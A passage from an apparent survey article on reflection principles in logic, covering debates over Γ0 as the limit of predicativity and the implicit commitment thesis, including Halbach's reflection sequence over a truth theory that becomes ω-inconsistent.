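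The choice of NFA, with its unrestricted use of "for every number", matters because the method does not produce Γ0 from every starting theory. Feferman and Strahm's system of finitist reasoning is also an unfolding, but its limit is ε₀, and the unfolding of a theory of feasible computation contains only functions computable in polynomial time.

### Weaver's challenge: is Γ0 too small?

Weaver holds that no coherent position would lead someone to accept every ordinal below Γ0 but not Γ0 itself. Weaver's argument uses the sequence 1, ε₀, φ_{ε₀}(0), and so on, whose limit is Γ0. The predicativist is supposed to be able to prove that each of these ordinals is well-ordered, and the same reasoning leads from each one to the next. Someone who understands ordinary induction should therefore be able to conclude that every ordinal in the sequence is well-ordered, and hence that Γ0 is too.

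Weaver gives a version for the full reflective closure that does not use ordinals. A computer can list the sentences that Ref*(PA(P)) proves to be true. "Every sentence on this list is true" is a single sentence in the same language, and is grounded and true. Ref*(PA(P)) cannot prove this sentence, because it would then prove that 0=1 is not on the list, and hence prove its own consistency. But someone who accepts all of Ref*(PA(P)) seems to have every reason to accept the sentence. Feferman's argument against a second truth predicate does not apply, since the sentence uses only the first.

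Kreisel had anticipated the objection for progressions and replied that the general principle involves the concept of predicative proof, which has no place in predicative mathematics. Weaver answers that each single step involves the same concept. He adds that, by Kreisel's reasoning, a predicativist could accept individual inferences by modus ponens but not the general rule.

Friedman (2006), in *Weaver's error?*, a message to the mailing list on which Franzen had written, gives a better reply. Following a rule that leads from A to A* is different from accepting that the rule is valid. Only someone who accepts its validity is committed to "if A, then A*", which the induction needs. Feferman describes the predicativist from outside and claims only that she follows the rule. William Tait similarly observed that every deduction in a system can be valid on some conception even though the general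 statement that they are valid is not. Weaver (2006), in *Feferman-Schutte*, agrees that one cannot rule this out in advance, but points out that the usual argument for Γ0 begins with a theory the predicativist can accept as a whole, and then adds reflection because she accepts it. Feferman also replied to Weaver but, by Weaver's account, did not directly answer this point.

Friedman's distinction is legitimate, and it resembles the distinction in Löb's theorem between accepting each proof and proving that all proofs are correct. But it is hard to reconcile with the original reason for adding reflection. The predicativist was supposed to add reflection because she recognised that her theory was sound, and someone who merely follows a rule has not recognised this. If she does recognise it at each step, always for the same reason, we need an explanation of why she cannot recognise that the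 reason applies at every step.

Friedman also notes that the objection would apply to any closed analysis of what a reasoner can accept. That seems nearly right, though Weaver allows for exceptions. A finitist, for instance, may be unable to treat an infinite collection of statements as a legitimate object, but a predicativist who accepts the set of natural numbers does not have that limitation. No one disputes that Γ0 is the exact limit of several well-defined procedures, but nobody in this exchange has given a convincing reason why a person who understood one of those procedures would have to stop at Γ0.

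### Weaver's challenge: are the systems too strong?

Weaver's other charge is that a predicativist is not entitled to take some of the steps that lead up to Γ0. In a progression, the doubtful step is the inference from induction for sets to the soundness of a theory. In Ref*(PA(P)), it is the combination of the substitution rule with the axiom that P(n) is true exactly if P holds of n. If P were a mere placeholder, we could replace it in "the sentence P(5) is true exactly if P holds of 5", first with "is even" and then with "is odd". The left side would stay the same, because it contains only the code of the sentence P(5), while the right side would change from false to true. So the axiom makes sense only if P stands for one fixed set. The substitution rule avoids an outright contradiction because it applies only to theorems without T, but the proofs of those theorems may still use the axiom.

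Feferman saw the problem and called it "the weakest point of the case for reflective closure having fundamental significance". He did prove that the rule does not lead to falsehoods. As *Nonclassical truth with classical strength* (2020) explains, he showed how to construct a truth predicate relative to any set X of numbers, with P standing for X. A theorem that contains P but not T therefore holds for every set, and one may replace P with any formula that defines a set. This does not answer Weaver's objection, because the formulas that matter contain T, and a predicativist cannot assume that they define sets.

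The unfolding of NFA has a similar rule and faces a similar objection. Weaver objected even more strongly to its operator that yields the least solution of a recursive definition, because he thought it presupposed generalised inductive definitions. That objection applies to the original version, but the later version that Strahm presents does not require the solution to be the least one and still has the strength of RA<Γ0.

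If the second charge is right, the agreement of so many systems on Γ0 is weak evidence that Γ0 is the limit of predicativity. Weaver points out that they all use essentially the same proof of well-ordering, and that Feferman designed the later ones when Γ0 already seemed correct. Weaver's alternative uses intuitionistic logic and a hierarchy of truth predicates, none of which applies to itself, and he argues that it lets a predicativist reach the small Veblen ordinal, which is much larger than Γ0. *Poincaré–Weyl's predicativity* (Avron 2024) also goes beyond Γ0, but uses a set theory based on the idea that a predicative definition must keep its meaning as the universe of sets grows. Both arguments depend on a particular account of predicativity, and Friedman doubts that the word names a single notion that an analysis could get right.

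## The implicit commitment thesis and the arguments for it

Autonomous progressions and reflective closures both rest on the idea that someone who accepts a theory ought to accept its soundness too. In 1962 Feferman wrote that the axioms a reflection principle adds "express a certain trust" in the earlier axioms. In 1988 he described reflection as finding out what someone who accepts a basic system ought to accept "on the same fundamental grounds". His paper on reflective closure describes larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". But according to Horsten's *On Reflection* (2021), Feferman never described the reasoning that leads a person from the theory to the reflection principle.

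Walter Dean named the idea the implicit commitment thesis in 2015. In his version, anyone who accepts the axioms of a mathematical theory S is thereby committed to accepting some further statements that the language of S can express but S neither proves nor refutes. Dean stated the thesis to argue against it, using positions from which one might accept a theory and nothing more. In Halbach's version, the further statements express the soundness of S, and one can repeat the step into the transfinite.

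Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, mentions a supposed consequence of the thesis, that consistency proofs can never give us a reason to believe that a theory is consistent. This is presumably because anyone who accepts the theory is already committed to its consistency. Heck examined a sample of the arguments for the thesis, found them all inadequate, and suggested that a soundness proof serves to explain why a reflection principle is true, not to justify it.

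### What the thesis leaves open

The thesis can't apply to every theory. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, settles every sentence of its language, so it leaves no independent statements to accept. PA + ¬Con(PA) is incomplete, but it refutes its own consistency statement. Dean therefore considers only ω-consistent theories that have a computable list of axioms and include elementary arithmetic (EA). Halbach objects that a person must be able to tell whether her theory meets the conditions, or she could never make her commitment explicit. Few people could check that their theory is ω-consistent. So Halbach applies the thesis even to PA + ¬Con(PA), whose adherents would then have contradictory commitments.

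"Accept" is just as unclear. For Halbach, it means using a theory and not merely studying it. Nobody accepts group theory in this sense, because its axioms hold of some structures and not of others, so we can't ask whether they are simply true. For Horsten, a person who fully accepts PA relies on its theorems, perhaps even in designing a bridge, and believes each axiom to the highest possible degree. Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A Theory of Implicit Commitment for Mathematical Theories*, work with justified belief instead, because they find no agreed account of acceptance.

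The further statements could be anything from Con(S) to global reflection, although Dean's wording excludes global reflection for a theory without a truth predicate.

The main difficulty is the word "committed". Głowacki and Łełyk (2024), in *Reflecting on believability*, distinguish a strong reading, on which someone who accepts S is obliged to accept the further statements, from a weak one, on which she is entitled to accept them or justified in doing so. Horsten rejects the strong reading, which he finds in Feferman's "ought to accept", and defends the claim that one can come to know the further statements without justifying them. Colclough (2023), in *Implicit Commitments of Theories of Arithmetic*, found that this literature uses warrant, trust, acceptance and justified belief, with no clear way to understand them uniformly. The choice of reading affects which views conflict with the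 thesis. Colclough (2024) calls Dean's thesis incompatible with the view that a person may rationally accept S and nothing beyond its consequences. This is correct on the strong reading, but on the weak reading such a person has no obligation to accept the further statements, even though she could have known them.

### The argument from oddness

Halbach wrote in 2011 that accepting a theory without believing in its consistency strikes many logicians "at least as odd ...". *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) starts from this remark. Someone might use PA to settle questions about numbers while thinking that PA may well prove 0=1. If it does, it proves every sentence, so a proof of any particular sentence gives her no reason to believe it. Her doubt therefore seems to take away her reason for using PA.

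Brauer develops this thought and finds two gaps in it. The first is that an inconsistent theory can still be useful in practice. Some theories are "almost consistent", meaning that any proof of a contradiction in them would be too long for anyone to carry out. A person could rely on such a theory all her life without harm. The second, more serious gap is that the argument concerns practical reason. It shows that relying on S makes little sense unless S is consistent, but this is not evidence that S is consistent, just as deciding to cross a bridge is not evidence that the bridge will hold.

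Even if we set these gaps aside, the argument supports some reflection principles better than others. It works best for Con(S), but it also has some force for local reflection. Someone who accepts PA but suspects that it proves a certain false sentence φ is in an awkward position, because she would have to accept φ if she were shown the proof. As Brauer puts it, it would be perverse to accept some axioms and not admit that you will accept whatever you can prove from them.

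Someone who accepts PA but doubts uniform reflection for it has to take seriously the possibility that PA proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on although ∀x φ(x) is false. This is odd if she is sure that every number has a numeral, which Brauer points out is an extra assumption. Moreover, EA together with uniform reflection for EA has the same theorems as PA. If the oddness were enough to establish uniform reflection, it would do so for EA too, and anyone who accepted EA but not induction for more complicated formulas would be incoherent. Such a person may be too cautious, but her position is coherent.

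The argument applies to any theory a person has already accepted. If she accepts PA + Con(PA), it would be equally odd for her to doubt that theory's consistency, so she can repeat the step any finite number of times. But to reach stage ω she has to accept infinitely many theories at once, and the fact that it would be odd to doubt a theory she has accepted is no reason to accept a new one.

### Two conditions on commitments

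Łełyk and Nicolai wanted to argue for uniform reflection from weaker assumptions. Their account, which appeared in its final form as *A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), assigns to each theory S a set I(S) of sentences that anyone with a justified belief in S is committed to. By a theory they mean a particular description of some axioms. They place two conditions on I.

- **Invariance.** Suppose that some elementary function turns every proof in S′ into a proof of the same sentence in S, and that EA proves this. Then I(S) contains everything in I(S′). (Elementary functions are those that a computer can work out in a time bounded by some fixed number of nested exponentials.)
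- **Axiomatic reflection.** If EA proves that, for every number n, φ(n) is an axiom of S, then I(S) contains ∀x φ(x).

They also assume that I(S) contains the logical consequences of its members. They call this uncontroversial, but Colclough argues that, on some views of arithmetic, accepting S commits one to each of two theories, T₁ and T₂, but not to their combination.

The consistency of PA is the simplest example. As before, let A(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in PA".

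1. EA, like PA, proves that PA proves A(n) for every n.
2. Let PA′ be EA with all the sentences A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on as additional axioms. By line 1, we can turn any proof in PA′ into a proof in PA. So by invariance, I(PA) contains everything in I(PA′).
3. EA proves that every A(n) is an axiom of PA′, because we defined PA′ that way. So by axiomatic reflection, I(PA′) contains ∀x A(x), which is Con(PA).
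4. By line 2, I(PA) contains Con(PA).

To get uniform reflection for a formula φ(x), we replace A(n) with the sentences "if p codes a proof of φ(n) in PA, then φ(n)", one for each pair of numbers p and n. PA proves each of these sentences. If p codes such a proof, PA proves φ(n), and the conditional follows. If p does not, PA can verify this by calculation, and the conditional again follows. Generalising over p and n gives the uniform reflection axiom for φ.

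Axiomatic reflection requires EA to prove in a single statement that φ(n) is an axiom for every n. If EA only had to prove this for each n separately, anyone who accepted PA would be committed to the consistency of ZFC, if ZFC is in fact consistent, which is far too much. We could add to PA every true sentence of the form "no number below n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". PA proves all of these by calculation, so invariance would apply. If ZFC is consistent, EA can also verify for each n that the sentence is on the list. The actual condition blocks this argument because proving in a single statement that the sentence is on the list for every n would amount to proving Con(ZFC).

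Neither condition is strong by itself. Invariance holds if I(S) is just S. For PA with its usual axioms, axiomatic reflection adds nothing that PA doesn't already prove. The two are strong together because invariance lets us replace the usual axioms with a list of theorems chosen for the purpose, and axiomatic reflection then generalises from the list. In effect, one may accept ∀x φ(x) whenever EA proves that S proves every φ(n). Logicians call this Kleene's rule. Łełyk and Nicolai themselves point out that it is equivalent to uniform reflection and needs just as much justification.

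They reply that each condition preserves justified belief. Invariance does so because the person can follow the transformation of the proofs. Axiomatic reflection does so because it is "deductively light". A computer can check what counts as an axiom, the condition adds nothing to a theory like PA, and it carries less risk of error than uniform reflection. Their example of the lower risk is FS, a theory of truth due to Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard, which proves no arithmetical falsehoods but is ω-inconsistent. Uniform reflection for FS leads to a contradiction, but axiomatic reflection does not.

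This defence seems incomplete to me, because the derivation applies axiomatic reflection to PA′, where it is not light and immediately yields Con(PA).

Adding invariance makes the commitments inconsistent for FS too, as Łełyk and Nicolai acknowledge. Someone who doubts uniform reflection can accept each condition for ordinary lists of axioms and still refuse to generalise from a list like the one for PA′.

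The two conditions commit a person to one round of uniform reflection and no more, because they hold if I(S) consists of the theorems of S + RFN(S). Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, therefore studied what happens when a person's commitments create new commitments. Their construction alternates between theories that describe what she is committed to so far and theories that collect the resulting commitments. It yields α rounds of uniform reflection for every α below ω², and they conjecture that the limit is ω^ω. Either bound is far below ε₀, even though the construction fixes a long ordering in advance and does not require the person to prove it well-ordered.

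The same paper extends the approach to set theory, where most objects have no names. If ZFC has names for the finite ordinals, the argument gives Con(ZFC) and uniform reflection for statements about natural numbers. Adding a constant for every set does not yield more, because the axioms of ZFC do not mention these constants. A proof of φ(c) for a new constant c therefore already gives a proof of ∀x φ(x), and the two conditions add nothing. Łełyk and Nicolai prefer a version of invariance that compares theories by translating their languages into each other.

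### Believable sentences

Cezary Cieśliński's *The Epistemic Lightness of Truth* (2017) starts from an analysis of acceptance. To accept S is to believe that, for every theorem of S, there is a reason to believe it that is normally good enough. Cieśliński calls a sentence with such a reason believable, and adds a predicate B for this to the language of S. As Łełyk and Nicolai present it, the resulting theory, Bel(S), has three axioms and a rule:

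- Every theorem of S is believable.
- If φ and φ → ψ are believable, so is ψ.
- If it is believable that φ(n) is believable for every n, then ∀x φ(x) is believable.
- Necessitation: from a proof of φ in Bel(S), infer that φ is believable.

The commitments of S are the sentences that Bel(S) proves to be believable. For PA, they include Con(PA). Since PA proves every A(n), the first axiom implies that every A(n) is believable. By necessitation, it is believable that every A(n) is believable, so the third axiom implies that ∀x A(x) is believable. The same argument works for uniform reflection and can be repeated with the newly believable sentences. Cieśliński showed that the commitments include ω rounds of uniform reflection.

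It does not follow that anyone must believe these sentences. A better reason can override a normally good one, and Łełyk and Nicolai note that a sentence and its negation could both be believable. On Cieśliński's account, a person may move from "φ is believable" to φ only if she has no overriding reason against it.

Necessitation is the most doubtful part. In the argument for Con(PA), it is applied to "every A(n) is believable", which is a theorem of Bel(PA) but not of PA. Cieśliński defends this step on the grounds that a proof is itself a good reason to accept its conclusion. Łełyk and Nicolai agree about proofs in S, but ask why someone who accepts S should also accept proofs in Bel(S). They show that if S proves no false Σ1 sentences, and one may use necessitation only once and only on theorems of S, then the believable sentences of S's language are just the theorems of S. So the new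 commitments depend on the person's trust in her own reasoning about what is believable, and accepting S does not obviously include that trust.

In a detailed analysis of the strength of Bel(S), Głowacki and Łełyk define the theory's believable sentences within iterated reflection over S, which suggests that the predicate B adds no strength beyond that of reflection. They argue that their results favour believability over the main rival accounts of implicit commitment, but that it fails at one of the tasks Cieśliński designed it for.

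That task was to defend deflationism, the view that the equivalences between Tφ and φ are all there is to the meaning of truth. These equivalences do not prove general laws, such as the law that a conjunction is true exactly when both its parts are true. Adding uniform reflection makes the laws provable, so a deflationist could claim them as implicit commitments. But a familiar objection to deflationism is that such a thin notion should not help to prove anything new about other subjects. Głowacki and Łełyk find that a generalised form of this objection applies to the believability theory, so the theory does not show that truth is "epistemically light".

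### Consistency as a presupposition

Horsten offers a way to come to accept Con(PA) without an argument for it. It relies on Crispin Wright's notion of a cognitive project, which consists of a question and a procedure for answering it, such as "What time is it?" and looking at one's watch. A presupposition of a project is something one cannot doubt without doubting the point of the project or one's competence to carry it out. Wright holds that a person is entitled to rely on a presupposition if she has no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would involve further presuppositions that are no more secure. His main example is the existence of an external world.

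Horsten treats proving theorems in PA as a cognitive project that presupposes the consistency of PA. The argument starts with a mathematician who justifiably believes the axioms and has never wondered whether they are consistent. She first notices that she is disposed to accept each axiom, including any instance of induction, and concludes that she is disposed to accept every theorem. Then she realises that if she ever derived a contradiction, her commitment to PA would collapse. She can either accept PA less firmly or come to believe that it is consistent. Finally, she works out that the arithmetical sentence Con(PA) expresses this belief, provided it uses a standard definition of provability.

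She could also try to keep her full belief in every axiom while remaining agnostic about consistency. Horsten considers this irrational, because she would be giving each axiom the highest degree of belief while treating it as a real possibility that they cannot all be true. This reasoning makes the argument from oddness more precise but restricts it to people who have no doubts about any axiom. Someone who is only very confident of each axiom can consistently be less confident that all of them are true. Horsten knows mathematicians who have never seriously suspected a contradiction in ZFC but who, when they consider the question, accept the theory more cautiously.

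Wright allows her only to rely on the presupposition, but Horsten argues that she may also believe it, and that if she knew the axioms of PA, she now knows Con(PA). This step depends on her original justification. A person who trusts a guru merely because she assumes he is holy gains no entitlement by noticing that she relies on him. Halbach, by contrast, thinks that a soundness claim needs a proof.

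Horsten limits the argument to consistency, and says that a principle such as "everything PA proves is true" would need a more complex process, partly because the mathematician may not have a concept of truth. Repeating the argument is not straightforward either. It starts with axioms that she is justified in believing, but when Con(PA) is added to PA, she is entitled to the new axiom without having justified it. A second step would require the claim that one entitlement can support another, so the argument, if it works, establishes only a single step.

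### Mathematical certainty

Brauer aims for justification, which is stronger than entitlement, and for local reflection, which is stronger than consistency. To reach these stronger conclusions, Brauer considers only theories whose axioms are mathematically certain, meaning that there are no mathematical grounds for doubting them. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 is mathematically certain even if philosophical worries about whether numbers exist give some reason to doubt it, but the claim that a number is prime is not if the only evidence is a probabilistic test with a known error rate. Brauer's example of a certain theory is Robinson arithmetic, or Q, which has only a few simple axioms about zero, one, addition, multiplication and order, but is still subject to Gödel's theorem.

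The argument has two premises:

1. It is certain that if the axioms of S hold, and S proves φ, then φ holds.
2. If a conditional and its antecedent are both certain, so is its consequent.

If the axioms of S are certain, then so is □φ → φ. Brauer adds that the person must grasp the axioms under a description she recognises, and that □ must use this description. This excludes cases such as PA*, whose definition conceals Fermat's last theorem.

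The first premise contains the step that S cannot take. PA proves this step for Q, but by Löb's theorem PA does not prove it for PA itself, except when φ is already a theorem. Brauer supports the premise by pointing out that there is no plausible scenario in which the axioms hold and something provable from them fails. This resembles the proof in CT(PA) that PA is sound. But the person in Brauer's argument needs no theory of truth, because the argument is about what reasons for doubt there could be, and she need not be able to state it. Anyone rejecting the premise would have to find a mathematical reason to doubt that logic leads from correct axioms to correct conclusions, which is much harder than declining to accept uniform reflection.

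The argument does not extend easily to theories that we merely have good reason to believe, because a good reason to believe some axioms may not be a good reason to believe everything that follows from them. Gottlob Frege seems to have had good reasons to believe the system that Russell showed to be inconsistent in 1902, but they were not good reasons to believe 0=1, which follows from it. Brauer also remains neutral on uniform and global reflection, which require the person to know that every object has a name or to have a concept of truth.

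Unlike Horsten's entitlement, certainty carries over from a theory S to S with its local reflection principles, so the argument applies again to the larger theory. Brauer infers that nobody can be certain that a computable list of axioms yields all and only the mathematically certain sentences. If someone were, the consistency of the list would also be certain, but the list would not yield it. At a limit stage, the person must also recognise the combined axioms as ones she accepts. She can do this for the usual notation for ω, but for longer progressions she has to know that a notation names an ordinal, and the argument does not provide that knowledge. However far she extends PA in this way, she cannot prove Goodstein's theorem.

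## Objections to the implicit commitment thesis

Brauer's argument depends on how certain a theory's axioms are, regardless of why a person accepts them. Dean's 2015 objection concerns a person's reasons for accepting the axioms. He argued that some people have grounds for accepting a particular theory but not for accepting anything stronger, so accepting the theory does not commit them to its soundness.

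### Epistemic stability

Dean called a theory epistemically stable if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that does not oblige a person to accept anything its axioms do not prove. Brauer describes stability more strictly, as a position that warrants the theory and nothing stronger. The difference matters for the weak reading of the thesis, because someone with no obligation to accept a reflection principle may still be entitled to accept it. Stability is therefore compatible with Horsten's view in Dean's wording but not in Brauer's.

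Dean took one example from Tait's account of finitism, which starts from the idea that a number is a finite sequence. The basic operation is to make a sequence one element longer, and a finitist can repeat any operation she has already constructed. Repeating "add one" gives addition, repeating addition gives multiplication, and repeating multiplication gives exponentiation. Functions built this way are called primitive recursive. Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) consists of their defining equations and induction for formulas without quantifiers, and Tait held that a finitist can prove exactly the theorems of PRA. He thought that any plausible attempt to construct a further finitist function would produce one that is either not finitist or still primitive recursive.

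Uniform reflection would take the finitist far beyond primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). Adding it to elementary arithmetic (EA), which is weaker than PRA, gives Peano arithmetic (PA). So if she were committed to uniform reflection even for EA, she would be committed to all of PA's induction axioms. These axioms let one define the Ackermann function, which is computable but grows faster than every primitive recursive function.

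Dean's other example is Daniel Isaacson's thesis that PA is complete for purely arithmetical truth. Isaacson counts a truth as arithmetical if we can perceive it directly from our grasp of the structure of the natural numbers, or from other arithmetical truths. He thinks the axioms of PA pass this test and the Gödel sentence for PA does not. To see that the Gödel sentence is true, we have to understand that it expresses its own unprovability in PA and see that PA is consistent. Isaacson calls provability and consistency "hidden" higher-order concepts, because the sentence itself mentions only numbers. Goodstein's theorem fails the test because its proof uses infinite ordinals.

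As Colclough (2024) stresses in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance*, someone who accepts PA for Isaacson's reasons, often called a first-orderist, may well believe that PA is consistent, but on grounds other than her acceptance of PA. It is less clear that the boundary of arithmetic lies where Isaacson puts it. Nicolai and Piazza (2018), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, point out that PA itself proves that many infinite orderings, those below ε₀, are well-ordered. If infinitary ideas are foreign to arithmetic, we would expect them to be foreign below ε₀ too.

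Nicolai and Piazza add a third example, in which even trusting pure logic commits someone to more than they accept. The mathematician Edward Nelson doubted that 2ⁿ exists for every number n. Calculating 2ⁿ step by step takes about 2ⁿ steps, so he thought the usual argument that the calculation always ends was circular. A theory called S¹₂, whose functions are those computable in polynomial time, fits this view. Nicolai and Piazza show that S¹₂ proves all of PA's induction axioms if we add uniform reflection for pure logic, which covers only what logic proves without any axioms of arithmetic. The proof resembles the one for EA but uses an extra device to keep the derivations short enough for S¹₂. So Nelson could not accept uniform reflection for logic without also accepting that 2ⁿ always exists.

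These examples are strongest against uniform reflection. Brauer's thesis concerns local reflection, and one can accept that PRA does not prove 0=1 without believing in the Ackermann function. But PRA does not prove Con(PRA), so if Tait's finitist is committed to Con(PRA), PRA is not stable.

### Commitments that add no arithmetic

Nicolai and Piazza reply that accepting a theory always carries some commitment, but the commitment need not include any new sentence of arithmetic. Their "semantic core" of a theory S has a truth predicate T, the compositional axioms for truth, and the single statement that all of S's axioms are true. It does not extend induction to formulas containing T. Graham Leigh proved in 2015 that if S includes EA, the semantic core proves no sentence in the language of S that S does not already prove. For theories like Nelson's, which are weaker than EA, Nicolai and Piazza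 could offer only a conjecture.

The restriction on induction is essential. Suppose a theory allows induction only for simple formulas, and we let these formulas contain T. Then "φ(x) is true" is a simple formula however many quantifiers φ has, because it contains only the code of φ. We get induction for φ from induction for this formula and the equivalence between "φ(x) is true" and φ(x). Even S¹₂ would then prove all the induction axioms of PA.

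Nicolai and Piazza justify restricting induction by arguing that it is a mathematical principle, not a principle about truth. They cite Hartry Field, who traced the justification for induction to the fact that the natural numbers are linearly ordered and each has only finitely many predecessors. But that fact supports induction for any property of numbers, including the property of coding a true sentence. A first-orderist would have to reply, with Isaacson, that induction for new vocabulary draws on higher-order ideas.

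Someone who accepts only the semantic core of PA is in a rather odd state of mind. She believes that all the axioms are true and that each rule of logic leads from truths to truths, but she does not conclude that all the theorems are true, because this takes an induction on the length of proofs. Nor can she accept, as a separate principle, that truth is closed under logical reasoning, since Con(PA) would follow. Nicolai and Piazza anticipate the complaint that this is artificial and answer that they only wanted to find out whether a person who regards a theory S as stable can consistently accept a version of the thesis. Anything beyond the core depends on her reasons for accepting S, and Feferman's reasons support reflection principles while Isaacson's do not.

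The reply works less well for Tait's finitist, although Nicolai and Piazza apply it to her too. Tait says she cannot recognise the validity of PRA as a whole, because that requires the general notion of a function, which she lacks. But the semantic core includes the statement "All the axioms of PRA are true", which is about PRA as a whole.

Colclough explains why the original claims had to change. Dean's thesis says that everyone who accepts S is committed to sentences that S does not prove, while S is stable if someone can accept it without such a commitment. Given a few assumptions that are hard to deny, the thesis contradicts the claim that S is stable. Colclough therefore weakens both. A theory is stable in the weaker sense if accepting it creates no obligation to accept unprovable sentences *in its own language*, and the weaker thesis allows the additional commitments to be in *any*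 language. *The Implicit Commitments Thesis Meets the Tarski Boundary* (Łełyk 2019) also separates a weak thesis from the strong one that Dean criticised. The semantic core shows how the weaker claims can both hold, but Colclough finds problems in Nicolai and Piazza's account of the first-orderist and proposes a different set of commitments for her.

This reconciliation gives Dean most of what he wanted. Turing and Feferman needed new sentences of arithmetic at every step, but adding semantic cores any finite number of times produces none, so a person with only these commitments could not begin to extend PA as a progression does.

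Adding new vocabulary may also make a theory unstable. In *Stable and Unstable Theories of Truth and Syntax*, Mount and Waxman consider theories of truth that keep numbers separate from the expressions that truth applies to. They argue that a theory of numbers and a theory of expressions can each be stable on their own but unstable together.

Maciej Głowacki and Matteo Zicchetti continue the debate in *Implicit commitments, epistemic stability, and the acceptability of consistency* (2026). In the thesis they discuss, as Halbach quotes it, consistency is the standard example of an implicit commitment. Colclough's compromise does not cover this version of the thesis, because Con(S) is a sentence in the language of S.

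### Who can reflect on a theory

Brauer defends commitments in the language of S by restricting the thesis to people who grasp S under a description that they can recognise as a set of statements they accept. Tait's finitist accepts each definition by primitive recursion when she meets it, but she does not accept all of PRA under any description, so she is not a counterexample. Brauer had independent reasons for this condition, since nobody can grasp infinitely many axioms except through a description of them.

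Friedman made a similar distinction for the predicativist, who follows a rule without accepting that it is valid, but it was hard to see what stopped her from recognising its validity. Tait does have an explanation for the finitist, who lacks a concept that the general statement requires. But this defence also removes a standard example of someone who accepts a theory. If Tait is right, "accepting PRA" is an outsider's description of the finitist, and only people who are not finitists in his sense can reflect on PRA.

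Brauer concedes more to Isaacson. A person needs the general concept of a proof to see that □φ → φ is true for PA. A very intelligent animal might understand numbers well enough to reason correctly with the axioms of PA and still lack this concept. Brauer therefore limits the thesis to creatures that have the concept, and points out that thousands of undergraduates acquire it every year.

This restriction matters little for human mathematicians, because Isaacson describes what follows from a grasp of the natural numbers alone, and every actual mathematician understands more than that. But the commitment now comes from accepting PA together with understanding proof, so a critic can ask whether it was ever implicit in PA.

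The argument for uniform reflection in *A theory of implicit commitment* rules out this kind of compromise. If its two conditions hold for everyone with a justified belief in a theory, then anyone with a justified belief in PRA is committed to uniform reflection for PRA, and so to all of PA's induction axioms. Someone who finds Tait's finitism coherent has to reject one of the conditions, at least for the finitist.

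### When reflection leads to contradiction

Another objection is that accepting a theory might commit a person to a contradiction. This happens with PA + ¬Con(PA), which refutes its own consistency statement. Halbach calls this example silly, since nobody has a good reason to accept the false extra axiom. A serious version, which Halbach calls the overthinking objection, needs a reasonable theory that becomes inconsistent when reflection principles are added. If such theories exist and the thesis is correct, one should check the consistency of the whole progression built on a theory as well as that of the theory itself.

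Halbach's main candidate is a theory of truth designed for proving that logic is sound. We can call it RL(0), since Halbach uses RL(1), RL(2) and so on for the theories that result from reflecting on it. RL(0) consists of PA with induction for all formulas, including those that contain T, and the axioms of CT(PA) for ¬, ∧ and ∀, extended to sentences that contain T. It has no axiom about the truth of equations, so it does not even prove that "2 + 2 = 4" is true. But it does prove that every sentence provable in logic without identity is true. For example, it proves, as a single statement, that every sentence of the form "φ or not φ" is true. It proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove.

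RL(n+1) adds global reflection to RL(n). This is the axiom, stated with the truth predicate T, that everything RL(n) proves is true. RL(0) proves the correct equations and refutes the incorrect ones, so RL(1) proves the missing facts about equations, that the correct ones are true and the incorrect ones are not. From this, RL(1) derives Tφ(x) ↔ φ(x) for every formula φ of arithmetic. Each later theory proves uniform reflection for the one before it, restricted to arithmetical formulas.

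Every RL(n) proves only true sentences of arithmetic, and so does their union, RL(ω), because T can be given a suitable meaning for each RL(n) while the numbers remain the ordinary ones. For RL(0), let T apply to exactly those sentences that hold of the natural numbers when the T inside them applies to nothing. The three axioms are then correct, because a conjunction holds exactly if both its parts hold, and similarly for the others. For RL(1), let T apply to exactly those sentences that hold when the T inside them has this first meaning. Everything that RL(0) proves is now true, as RL(1) requires. Repeating this step gives a suitable meaning for RL(2), and so on.

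Yet RL(ω) is ω-inconsistent, like PA + ¬Con(PA): for some formula A, it proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, but also that some number does not have the property A. No single proof uses all of these statements, so the theory can still be consistent, but they cannot all hold of the ordinary natural numbers, whatever T means. The proof for RL(ω) goes back to Vann McGee's work in 1985. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence μ that heads the following list:

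- μ₀ is μ itself.
- μ₁ is the sentence "μ₀ is true".
- μ₂ is the sentence "μ₁ is true", and so on.

The lemma lets us choose μ so that RL(0) proves that μ is equivalent to "for some n, μₙ is not true".

1. Assume ¬μ. Then μₙ is true for every n. In particular μ₀, which is μ, is true.
2. Each sentence "μₙ is true" is itself on the list, as μₙ₊₁, so by the assumption it is true. By the axiom for ∀, the sentence "for every n, μₙ is true" is therefore true.
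3. RL(0) proves that this sentence is equivalent to ¬μ. In RL(1) the equivalence is therefore true, and so ¬μ is true. By the axiom for negation, μ is not true, which contradicts line 1. So RL(1) proves μ.
4. Since RL(1) proves μ₀, RL(2) proves that μ₀ is true. This is μ₁, so RL(3) proves that μ₁ is true, and so on. RL(ω) therefore proves, for each number n, that μₙ is true.
5. RL(ω) also proves μ, which means that some μₙ is not true.

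The next round makes the theory inconsistent. PA can formalize line 4 and so prove, in a single statement, that RL(ω) proves every μₙ. RL(ω+1) adds that everything RL(ω) proves is true, so every μₙ is true, which contradicts μ. Adding uniform reflection for RL(ω) has the same effect, because it also turns the separate results of line 4 into a general statement.

Someone who started with RL(0) and checked only its arithmetical consequences would have found nothing wrong at any finite round of reflection. Yet the union RL(ω) is nearly the same theory as FS, which Łełyk and Nicolai used as an example of a theory that cannot consistently be extended with uniform reflection. Halbach's construction shows that reflecting on a much more innocuous theory can lead to such a theory.

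### Are the starting theories reasonable?

Halbach finds RL(0) reasonable because it is ω-consistent, arithmetically sound and the natural theory for proving that logic is sound. One could reply that it is as unreasonable as PA + ¬Con(PA), but Halbach points out that we would then need an account of what makes a theory unreasonable.

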